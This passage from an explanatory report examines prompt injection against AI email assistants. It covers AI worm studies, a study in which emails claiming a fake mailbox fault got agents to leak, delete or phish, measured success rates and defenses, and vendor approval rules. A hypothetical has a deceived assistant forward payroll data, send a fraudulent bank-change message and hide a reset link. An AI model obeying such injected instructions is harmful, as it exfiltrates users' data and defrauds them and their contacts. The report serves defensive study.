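The strongest evidence from widely used software involves chat channels, not email. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. One message could get an agent to write the attack into its startup instructions, run it after each restart and pass it on to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials and spread through up to five agents in a row. Running each agent in a sandbox, which kept it from changing its own startup files, stopped the attack completely.

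The chains often broke because the models reworded the attack as they passed it on. A worm that relies on a model to copy its text needs accurate copies, which are easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails the model read. It caught every worm in their main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of harmless drafts, but they didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. With a forwarding tool, an attacker could avoid relying on the model to copy the text, because the mail program would copy the whole message.

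Some AI worms target systems other than email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a worm that used a language model to break into computers on a contained network. Neither paper gives a rate for spread between mailboxes.

### Have these attacks happened outside research?

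There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal using an injected email to make someone's assistant send mail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Morris II as evidence that an email worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public mail systems. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, covers Claude's ability to send Gmail messages without approval if the user enables this. It classifies the feature as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

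The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, particularly about worms, since a large outbreak would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about theft from individual mailboxes, because a victim who found a strange message in their sent folder would probably suspect a stolen password, and investigators might not check what the assistant had read that day. Assistants that send mail by themselves are also fairly new, so criminals have had few targets until recently.

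### Marta's outbox

Marta's assistant can now send, reply and forward without asking her. She asks it to deal with the day's mail, and it reads the stranger's message along with the rest.

The assistant forwards the email with the payroll file to the stranger. At the previous level, the stranger needed Marta to overlook an extra address in a draft. Now the assistant sends everyone's salaries and bank details in one action, and nobody can get them back.

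The assistant also emails the colleague who releases payments, without showing Marta a draft, and says that the supplier has changed banks. The message comes from Marta's account, in the same thread as the real invoice, so her colleague updates the account number and pays.

The stranger has already requested a password reset at a service Marta uses for work. The assistant forwards the reset link and trashes the original message. The service doesn't require a second login step, so the stranger soon logs in as Marta.

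Finally, the assistant forwards the stranger's email to 20 of Marta's contacts, with a short note asking them to read it. With the illustrative numbers above, two of these contacts have assistants that act on their own, and one of those assistants follows the email's instructions.

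## How often do these attacks succeed, and does the rate rise with capability?

The worm example assumed that an injected email works on half of the assistants that act alone. Measured rates range from zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the attack, the model and how testers count successes.

Wu and colleagues ran the most detailed study of email agents. They used one kind of attack for four goals, from a false answer to a phishing email sent in the victim's name, so the results help show whether an attack is less likely to succeed when its goal is more harmful.

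### An attack disguised as a repair

Most prompt injections are orders to do something unrelated to the user's request. For example, the user wants a summary, but the injected email contains an order to forward private mail. Models have become fairly good at ignoring such orders.

The emails in this study instead report a technical fault in the mailbox and present the harmful action as the repair. Deleting messages or sending one to an outside address then looks like a step the model must finish before it can answer the user. The fault doesn't exist, but the agents had no routine for checking this with the mail provider.

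The team had a language model write the emails and tested them on agents built with four frameworks, which are kits of ready-made software for building agents. Each agent ran on one of six models, three from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5). For every pairing of a goal with a model, the team used five emails and tried each on all four frameworks, which makes

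4 goals × 6 models × 5 emails × 4 frameworks = 480 trials

The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 cases, or 73.54 percent. Four standard templates for overriding a model's instructions succeeded between 4.58 and 8.13 percent of the time.

A technical tone explains only part of the gap. The team had a language model write attacks in the style of a mail administrator, without the structure of fault and repair, and these attacks succeeded 22.50 percent of the time. The most successful of the other attacks was TAP, which uses language models to refine an attack over many rounds and succeeded 33.13 percent of the time. The team refined the TAP emails against Vicuna, a much weaker model than the six targets. An attacker who practiced on a closer imitation of the targets, as MemGhost did, might succeed more often with TAP.

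Wu and colleagues also tested their attack with parts removed. It succeeded 23.13 percent of the time without the false fault, and 40.42 percent of the time with the fault but without the explanation linking it to the repair. Two people then read the models' recorded reasoning from the 353 successful attacks and concluded that the model had accepted the fault as real every time and put the repair ahead of the user's task. That supports the team's explanation, though the readers knew these attacks had succeeded, and a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted.

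### Four goals with similar odds

The team defined success separately for each goal, and each goal had 120 trials.

| Goal | What counted as success | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive output | The answer matches the attacker's text | 95 | 79.17% | 71.05–85.47% | 12 of 20 |
| Theft | A private email arrives in the attacker's inbox | 92 | 76.67% | 68.34–83.33% | 12 of 20 |
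| Mailbox damage | Ten or more junk drafts appear, or chosen emails disappear | 85 | 70.83% | 62.16–78.22% | 12 of 20 |
| Phishing | A contact receives a phishing email from the victim's account | 81 | 67.50% | 58.69–75.22% | 10 of 20 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well, and all four intervals overlap. According to a chi-squared test, chance alone would produce differences this large about 15 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between the goals is only two trials.

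There may still be a small real difference. The highest and lowest rates are 11.7 points apart, which would be barely statistically significant if those two were the only results. But with four results, a gap that large between the highest and lowest occurs fairly often by chance. The intervals are also too narrow, as stated in a note in the paper, because they were calculated as if every trial were independent, when each email appears in four trials. If an email always had the same result on all four frameworks, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

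The attack success rate depended more on the model than on the goal. Over all four goals, it ranged from 57.50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.00 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In this study, attempts to make the agent give a false answer succeeded about as often as attempts to make it send a private message to a stranger, but the consequences differed far more. A user can check a false answer against the original email, but can't recall a private message after a stranger has received it.

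The team varied the attacker's goal, but the agents generally had the tools for every goal. The finding therefore applies to an assistant that can already send mail. Its owner shouldn't expect the model to resist much harder just because the action is more serious. The finding doesn't show that an assistant with few tools is as easy to attack as one with many.

Models seem to resist serious actions more when the attack is cruder. Eight of the nine other attacks that the team tried succeeded most often at producing deceptive output. With TAP, deceptive output worked in 49.17 percent of trials and theft in 22.50 percent, and the intervals don't overlap. The story about a repair apparently removes most of this extra resistance.

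In 48 of the 127 failures, the model doubted the fault or didn't accept the proposed repair. It refused outright in 16 and asked for confirmation or further authorization in 12. In another 25, it went along with the attack but used the wrong tool or finished only part of the job. The remaining 26 attacks failed because the result didn't meet the team's definition of success, a tool was missing or the software broke down.

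In about a fifth of the failed attacks, the agent tried to carry out the attack but bungled it. A more competent model would bungle fewer attacks, so it could be easier to exploit unless it also got better at recognizing them.

### All 63 applications, sooner or later

The team then attacked 63 email applications built by others. It tested only theft, using invented private emails and accounts it controlled. Every application leaked the private email with each of the six models. On Gmail, the first success took an average of 1.84 attack emails, ranging from 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average was similar, 1.89, with GPT-5.2 across ten mail services.

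"All 63" sounds worse than 73.54 percent, but it measures something else. The team kept sending emails until one worked, and the paper mentions no limit on the number of tries. The Gmail tests covered 378 combinations of application and model and took 696 emails, so

378 / 696 ≈ 54 percent

of the emails succeeded. In the controlled trials, the rate for theft was 76.67 percent. A single email was therefore probably less effective against the finished applications than against the team's own test agents, even though every application failed in the end.

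The paper's total of 870 tests is also slightly too high. It appears to include the 63 tests of GPT-5.2 on Gmail twice, once in the comparison of models and once in the comparison of mail services. Counting them once leaves 807 separate combinations.

Six of the 63 applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, while the other 57 act without asking each time. Theft counted as successful only if the private email reached the attacker, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how that happened in an application that asks for confirmation. The tester may have approved the request, the applications may not have treated that particular message as sensitive, or the team may have used a looser definition of success for them. The paper doesn't give enough information to choose between these explanations, so the study can't show how much confirmation helps.

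Ordinary content filters offered little protection. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers from Hugging Face flagged between 5.00 and 9.17 percent of the team's emails. Large mail providers also look at who sent a message and how many people received it, which might matter more in a real campaign.

The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors. Twenty-two acknowledged it, including all four framework makers, and the reports led to 16 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. None of those flaws had a fix when the paper came out, so the researchers withheld the entry numbers.

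### Defenses that read the email and defenses that check the action

The team repeated the 480 trials with each of several defenses in place.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.54% |
| Four general methods for handling untrusted text | Warn the model about the email, repeat the user's request or mark where the email begins and ends | 71.25–72.92% |
| Three detectors | A language model looks for an attack in the email | 69.58–71.04% |
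| A warning written for this attack | Tells the model not to take serious actions because of an unverified mailbox fault | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's reasoning and planned action with the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Progent | Blocks tool calls outside what the user's task needs | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | Checks the fault with the mail provider, then checks whether the action fits the task | 0% |

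The first four defenses had little effect. They give the model advice about the text but leave it to decide whether the fault is real. AlignmentCheck and Progent did much better because they check the agent's next action. They still missed many attacks, since an action can fall within the user's task even when the reason for it is false.

No attack got past EmailStateGuard, the team's own prototype, in 480 trials. It checks what an email says against sources the attacker can't write to. If an email says the mailbox is full, for example, the guard checks with the mail provider how much space is left. Even if the mailbox really is full, the guard won't let the agent send a "backup" to an unknown address.

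The team built this guard for this attack, so the 0 percent success rate is little evidence of how it would handle others. The fake colleague's email in ShadowLeak didn't mention any mailbox fault, so the first check would have nothing to verify. The second check might still catch it, but the team didn't measure that. The paper also doesn't report how often any of these defenses blocked legitimate work, which matters because a guard that blocked every action would also score 0 percent.

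### How far the results carry

The paper is a preprint, and its 63 applications come from GitHub and Hugging Face. Fifty of them have a history of released versions and either an official website or documentation, so most are more than abandoned demonstrations. But large vendors add their own protections, so the results are a poor guide to Gemini in Gmail or Copilot in Outlook.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models than the ones tested, and trained them harder against prompt injection. The attack might work less often on these, but there seems to be no published test of this.

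### From an email contest to system cards

Microsoft instead measured such attacks with LLMail-Inject, a contest in which outsiders attacked an email assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released the entries as a public dataset in *LLMail-Inject*. The contest was adaptive, meaning that people could change their attacks in response to the defenses, so it is closer to how a real attacker works than a fixed list of emails. Adaptation also makes the overall share of successful entries hard to interpret, because contestants submit many failed experiments before finding one attack that works.

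The newest figures come mostly from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, which arrive in outside material such as email, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21 percent of the time against Astra and 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a success rate of 2.87 percent against the smaller GPT-6 Sol, so some users of the GPT-6 family may get much less protection than Astra's figure suggests.

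Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, found higher rates using 1,810 attacks from its public contests. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other result in its agent safety tests. It tested this resistance in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

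Google has published less. The news site VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents and found no prompt injection test in those for the Gemini 3 models. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker provides outside figures for Gemini 4. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate in the comparison. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can run, had the highest rate, at 94.3 percent. An email assistant's security can therefore depend heavily on its model, and users of small products often don't know which model they have.

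| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Each attack | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Each attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 2.0% |
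| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | At least one success in 15 | 2.3% |

None of these rates is specific to email. OpenAI used to publish a test of attacks through connectors, the closest test to an email assistant, but dropped it because recent models scored nearly perfectly. VentureBeat describes the version used for GPT-5.5 as a test of known attacks. A model can pass such a test and still be vulnerable to a new kind of attack, as the gap in success rates between the templates and the false repair shows.

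PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long tasks meant to be closer to office work, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than other benchmarks' attacks do, and that no other known benchmark has broken Gemini 4 Carbon. The second claim looks wrong or out of date, because Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5 percent attack success rate for that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to wait for independent confirmation of the first claim.

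### One try or a hundred

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show how reliable this formula is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the measured rates, and the middle column shows the values calculated by applying the formula to the first measured rate.

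| Attempts | Rate if attempts were independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works acceptably for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because scenarios differ. In some, the attack succeeds within a few tries, while in others it fails however many times the attacker tries. Readers therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 attempts from the rate after one, or the reverse.

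Anthropic reported a much lower rate for Opus 4.5 in browser use, roughly 1 percent (1.4 percent before rounding). The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment there too, but Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number of all attacks, while Gray Swan's 63 percent is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works. The two tests also used different attacks and settings, so the results wouldn't agree even if they were counted the same way.

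The same problem affects the figures for OpenAI's models. Fifteen independent attempts at OpenAI's own rate would give about 3 percent for Astra and 44 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan measured a higher rate for Astra, 8.5 percent, and a lower one for Sol, 27.0 percent, so no simple conversion would reconcile the two sets of figures.

### Who attacks, and where

The success rate also depends on the attacker. On the same six models, Wu and colleagues had a success rate of 4.58 percent with their simplest template and 16 times that with the false repair. OpenAI had people and GPT-Red, its automated attacker, attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of environments. According to IT Brief UK, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the people in 13 percent. Testing with people alone would have understated how vulnerable the model was.

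OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one type of attack worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is real progress, but OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, so Astra's 0.21 percent was measured against a kind of attacker it had trained against. Outside tests such as Gray Swan's are a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar attackers.

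The success rate also depends on the setting. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

These results complicate the finding that the goal hardly changes the odds of an attack succeeding. Giving an assistant a whole screen instead of a few mail tools may well make it both easier to deceive and more dangerous once deceived. But the two settings differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

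To compare two email assistants fairly, a tester would have to send both the same emails, allow the same number of tries, let the attacker adapt equally to each, and leave each product's normal protections on. To learn whether capability changes the success rate, the tester could then repeat the attack on one assistant, removing its tools one at a time. No published study seems to have done this for email.

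### What the rates mean for Marta

The success rate that matters for Marta depends on who is attacking her. If a criminal sends one injected email to each of 10,000 people, the rate per email matters. At a rate of 0.21 percent, about 21 of the emails would work if every recipient's assistant read the email.

The stranger in Marta's case wants her firm's money and can email her again tomorrow, so the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is more useful to Marta than the average success rate for a single email. She may not notice the failed attempts, because an assistant that ignores an injection can return a normal summary.

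If her assistant runs on a model with a low attack success rate, the stranger may need to send more emails or may give up. If one succeeds, the assistant's permissions determine whether it can only add a false line to her summary or can also send the stranger the payroll file.

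## Which actions do vendors put behind the user's approval?

When a model calls its send tool, the assistant's software can send the email immediately or wait for the user's approval. Most of the applications that Wu and colleagues tested didn't ask for approval each time. The largest vendors are stricter, but they differ in which actions need approval and who can turn off that requirement.

### How a confirmation works

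A confirmation is a step at which the software stops and a person must approve a specific action. For an email, it works like this:

1. The model writes a request to use the send tool, with the recipients, the subject and the text.
2. The software looks up the rule for that tool. If the rule is to ask, it holds the request.
3. The user sees the proposed action, with one button to approve it and another to reject it.
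4. If the user approves, the software passes the message to the mail service. If not, the message doesn't go out, and the assistant may carry on with the rest of the task.

The ordinary software around the model has to enforce the approval rule, because a deceived model can't be relied on to ask for approval. If the software in Anthropic's Chrome pilot had held every deletion until the user approved it, the "mailbox hygiene" email couldn't have led Claude to delete messages without approval.

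OpenAI uses a simple rule for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up themselves and can connect to outside services. According to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, the developer marks each operation as consequential or not. ChatGPT must always ask the user before a consequential operation, and it shows an "always allow" button only for other operations. If the developer leaves an operation unmarked, ChatGPT treats it as consequential unless it is a GET request, which normally just fetches data.

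The wording of an email can't affect this rule, because the rule depends only on the type of operation. But the default for GET requests is permissive, since loading a web address is also a GET request and the address can contain private data.

Consent given in the chat is less reliable than a click on a button, because the model has to interpret it. Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission* describes a user who asked Gemini to draft an email and then typed "copy paste format" to get it as plain text. Gemini reportedly took this as approval and sent the email. The story is unverified, but the weakness is real, because an injected email could include text that the model mistakes for the user's approval.

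### From reading to sending in 2026

At the start of 2026, the best-known assistants mostly read mail and wrote text for the user to send. Google built more of Gemini into Gmail that January, and *Gmail gets Gemini, but falls short of true agentic AI* (Jones, 2026) described the additions as automated to-do lists and email responses.

Vendors added the ability to send mail over the following months. By late April, a preview of Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for Outlook, Teams and stored files, could send mail. By 29 May, ChatGPT's apps could write to services such as Gmail and Outlook as well as read from them, according to OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* found that in June most paying ChatGPT users could send mail from the web version, but without attachments.

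Anthropic followed on 18 August, adding sending, replying and forwarding to Claude's Gmail connector for paying users. As Schoon notes in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, users could previously manage their inbox through Claude but had to send the mail themselves.

Google was more cautious with outside agents. It began offering them a standard connection to its office suite on 1 May, according to Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026). In June, a Google setup guide used creating drafts, not sending them, as its example of what an agent could do in Gmail through this connection.

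### Claude asks, except in Auto mode

By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* as it stood on 27 November 2026. The main exception is Auto mode, which lets Claude send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval.

Anthropic warns that Auto mode's check can miss risky actions, so it protects users less than a confirmation, which holds every message for the user's approval. Users who want to approve each message can switch to Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

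The default was simpler at launch. Schoon quotes Anthropic's support page from August, which described Claude as asking by default before each of these actions and didn't mention Auto mode. By November, Anthropic had added "outside Auto mode" to the same sentence. Someone who read about the feature in August may think the default is stricter than it is now.

The rule is also clearer for sending than for other changes. Anthropic lists 24 tools for the Gmail connector, but when it describes what Claude can do in Gmail, it mentions approval only for sending, replying and forwarding. It also says more generally that Claude asks before each action it takes on the user's behalf. This should cover trashing a message or creating a filter, though Anthropic doesn't name either.

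On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owners decide whether members can let these actions run without approving each one. An organization can also block reading email or require approval for it. Users can switch off specific tools, which is safer than relying on approval for tools they never need. For example, if a user switches off forwarding, an injected email can't produce a forwarding request that the user might approve by mistake.

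The confirmation is part of Anthropic's software, not Gmail. Google's permission screen already includes sending when a user connects the account, so Gmail presumably accepts whatever Anthropic's software passes on. Engadget notes that Claude warns users about prompt injection when they first allow it to send emails, and recommends leaving approval on.

### ChatGPT sorts actions by risk

OpenAI offers up to four settings, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described as follows on 1 September 2026.

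| Setting | Reading | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Automatic | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Usually automatic | Automatic | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic where supported |

According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, as it stood on 29 November, the "Allow low-risk actions" setting applies unless another setting overrides it. Sending an email apparently doesn't count as low-risk, because OpenAI gives it as the first example of an action that may need additional review. The other examples include deleting files, changing sharing settings and making purchases.

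OpenAI says a higher-risk action in ChatGPT "may require confirmation or be denied", but does not promise that ChatGPT will ask before every email. In TechRadar's test in June, ChatGPT asked for approval in a box that described the action and had Allow and Deny buttons. The reviewer clicked Details to see the exact email.

When ChatGPT asks for approval, some users can also choose "Always allow" for eligible personal accounts they have explicitly connected. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of workspaces that an employer or school manages, or for actions that need additional safety review. It doesn't specify whether sending mail always needs that review, so some personal users may be able to permanently turn off approval requests for sending mail.

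Administrators of a managed workspace have more control, since they can decide who may use an app, which of its actions are available, and when ChatGPT asks for approval. A firm could let ChatGPT read mail but not send it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that "Disable new actions" affects only actions OpenAI adds later, so it doesn't turn off sending if sending was already enabled.

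Setting names also change. In July OpenAI listed "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask", so instructions from that summer may refer to options users can no longer find.

ChatGPT can send plain-text mail from a shared Outlook mailbox, such as one that a whole accounts office uses, if the user already has permission to send from it. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* advises users to confirm the intended mailbox as well as the recipients before approving a message.

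OpenAI has a stricter rule for financial trades. The user has to confirm each trade separately in a process that the financial provider controls, and a saved permission in ChatGPT doesn't count. Gmail or Outlook could similarly require their own confirmation before sending a message from an assistant. That check would still work when the user had turned off the assistant's approval prompts, but otherwise the user would often have to approve the same message twice.

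### Copilot Cowork shows a preview

Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, as of 18 June 2026, calls approval the agent's "primary safety mechanism". Cowork pauses before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or modifies a file. According to Microsoft's April guidance for the preview version, the approval dialog shows a preview of the message for an email, but only a summary for some other actions. Medium-risk and high-risk actions are also labeled with their risk level.

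The user then has several choices:

- **Send** lets this one message go.
- **Don't ask again** also skips the question for similar actions in the same conversation.
- **Approve All** accepts several waiting requests at once.
- **Cancel** drops the action, and Cowork moves on with the rest of the task.

"Don't ask again" expires when the conversation ends, so it is narrower than a standing permission such as "always allow", which lets later actions run without confirmation. Cowork also lists these choices in a side panel where the user can review them. But a user who selects "Don't ask again" for one email hasn't seen the next one, which the assistant may not have written yet, so Microsoft goes too far when it claims that approval ensures no irreversible action happens without explicit consent.

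Cowork has safeguards for some actions besides sending. Before it creates an Outlook mail rule, it shows a card with exactly what the rule will do, which gives the user a chance to notice one that hides a supplier's messages. Cowork also can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, so an email like the one that got Comet to trash files in Google Drive couldn't get Cowork to delete files there.

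In June Cowork ran on Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The same model can therefore work under different approval rules in Microsoft's product and in Anthropic's own, so users can't tell from the model alone whether an assistant will ask before sending.

Microsoft tested whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients or acting without approval, but the card doesn't give the results. In its guidance on Cowork for personal accounts, Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and tells users to monitor the results closely. The guidance also says Copilot will ask for approval or hand control back to the user for sensitive actions.

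### What can Gemini send?

Google's documentation is less clear. *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*, as it stood on 25 August 2026, explains how to have Gemini draft a new email or suggest a reply. In June, TechRadar's reviewer asked Gemini to send an email, and it replied that it couldn't.

A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, and the other sources don't settle whether Gemini can send email. In March Google published a list of things the Gemini app can't do with Google Workspace, and sending mail wasn't on it. Workalizer quotes a different Google help page, according to which Gemini's Workspace extension can't create, draft or send emails. But Gemini in Gmail clearly can draft emails, so Google may have been describing different products at different times.

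Gemini in Gmail most likely writes drafts and leaves the user to send them. Anyone who needs to be sure can test this by asking Gemini to send a harmless message to their own address.

Google doesn't appear to have published a general rule about when Gemini must ask before acting on mail. Gemini asks for confirmation when it finds several events in an email that it could add to the calendar, but this seems meant to prevent mistakes rather than attacks. When Google explains how Gemini protects Workspace users from prompt injection, it describes filtering and warnings, not user approval.

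### The four products compared

The table gives the default for each action. "Not stated" means that the vendor's guidance has no clear rule for it.

| | Claude (Gmail connector) | ChatGPT | Copilot Cowork | Gemini in Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Apparently automatic | Usually automatic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Open a link | Not stated | Automatic if the exact address is already public, otherwise may warn | Not stated | Not stated |
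| Save a draft | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated | Drafts on request; confirmation not stated |
| Delete mail | Trash only; should ask under the general rule | Not stated for mail; may ask or refuse for files | Not stated for mail; can't delete stored files | Not stated |
| Send mail | Asks, except in Auto mode | May ask or refuse | Asks, with a preview | Not stated |
| Who can waive approval | The user; owners decide on Team and Enterprise plans | Some personal users; administrators set workspace rules | The user, for similar actions in one conversation | Not stated |
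| Date of guidance | 27 November 2026 | 1 September to 29 November 2026 | 27 April to 18 June 2026 | 25 August 2026 |

Three of the four vendors have a rule for sending, but only OpenAI clearly has one for opening links. Links and images have leaked mail from several assistants. Vendors may treat opening a page as a kind of reading. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may use information from a conversation to write a web search, although some connected sources restrict this. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot Cowork puts browser actions under existing tenant controls* (2026) reports that Cowork's browser tasks follow the organization's existing rules on websites and data loss. Such rules can block a known bad site, but they don't require the user's approval.

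The Microsoft guidance cited here is from April to June, and Cowork has changed since. By 22 August, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* listed writing files among the actions that need approval.

### Assistants that run without the user

An assistant that works at night or starts whenever a message arrives may need confirmation when the user isn't there to give it. The software can then wait for the user, refuse the action or go ahead without asking.

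Eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives. If an action needs approval, the task normally pauses until the user reviews it. The pause matters because a stranger can start the task just by sending an email. According to OpenAI, the user can also limit the task to messages with a particular sender or subject. Filtering by sender is safer because anyone can write a matching subject line, but it depends on identifying the sender correctly.

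The person who builds one of OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which organizations make for their staff, decides which actions it can take and when it asks users for approval. An employee who is careful with ChatGPT's approval prompts may therefore use an agent that a colleague has set up to ask much less often.

Cowork can run up to five scheduled prompts, such as a daily briefing at nine. When users activate one, they can run it immediately to watch it and approve its actions, or wait until the scheduled time for the first run. Microsoft's guidance doesn't explain what happens if a scheduled run needs approval while the user is away, but Cowork has a "Needs user input" status for tasks, which suggests that the run waits.

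Google is adding similar controls to Workspace Studio, where users build automated agents without writing code. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases*, from 17 August 2026, lists "human-in-the-loop" settings for administrators, which let an organization involve a person in a process that would otherwise run by itself.

The default for ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how an organization's agents behave. The customer-service agent that Zenity Labs attacked was built to answer strangers without human supervision, and requiring a person to approve each answer would have defeated much of its purpose.

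### Is it worth asking every time?

The main argument for approval is that it still works when the model has been deceived. Suppose an injected email has a chance *p* of getting the model to request a harmful message, and the user has a chance *m* of approving that request. The chance that the message goes out is then

*p* · *m*

Without a confirmation, *m* is 1. Wu and colleagues recorded 12 thefts in 20 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a user had to approve each message and wrongly approved one harmful request in ten, an invented rate, about 6% of attempts would succeed. This shows why approval is useful even with a model that is easy to deceive. A developer can also lower both the rate at which the model is deceived and the rate of wrongful approvals, by training the model better and making the confirmation prompt clearer.

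Approval also lets users catch mistakes that involve no attacker. When Claude gained the ability to send email, one user worried that it might reveal their costs or another client's intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. A preview would give that user a chance to stop such a message.

The argument against asking for approval every time is that it removes much of the benefit of automation. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complains about having to approve every small update to their project notes in Notion, a program for organizing work. They always approve the requests, so the prompts only slow them down.

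When users must approve each email, the time this takes is a smaller problem than having to be present. Approving 30 replies a day at ten seconds each takes five minutes, much less than writing them. But an assistant that must wait for approval of its first reply can't clear the inbox overnight.

The Notion user suggests narrower permissions, such as always allowing one kind of update, allowing changes to selected pages, or allowing bulk edits for the next 30 minutes. They would still want a prompt before anything destructive.

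A similar rule for email could let the assistant reply without approval to people the user has written to before, but require the user's approval for new addresses, attachments and forwarded mail. This would stop most direct theft by a stranger, including theft through a reply to the stranger's own email. It wouldn't stop a false message to a colleague, because the colleague is a known contact. None of the four vendors seems to describe such a rule for its assistant, although ordinary software could apply it without relying on the model's judgment.

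Asking before sending each message seems like the right default for most people. They send few enough emails through an assistant that the prompts take little time, while a leaked document can do a lot of harm. Approving every message would take much longer at a firm that answers thousands of routine requests, but such a firm can restrict what its agent can read and whom it can write to.

### Marta's prompt

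Marta's firm turns on approval. The stranger's email leads her assistant to try to send the same messages as before, but this time the software holds each one for her approval.

Marta asked for help with the day's mail, and now she sees a message that would send the payroll file to an address she doesn't know. She rejects it, then rejects the forwarded reset link and the messages to 20 of her contacts.

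The email to her colleague looks more ordinary. It has the right recipient, the right invoice and a polite sentence about new bank details. The software won't send it until she presses Send.

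## What can an injected email still do when sending needs approval?

If the software holds every outgoing message until the user approves it, deceiving the model is not enough to send mail. An injected email can still do harm through actions that don't need approval, including some that a vendor has exempted as safe. Users may also let a harmful message through because they gave permission in advance or didn't notice anything wrong.

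### What happens without a confirmation

Assistants often summarize mail, search it, load web addresses and save notes without asking. A rule about sending doesn't affect any of these.

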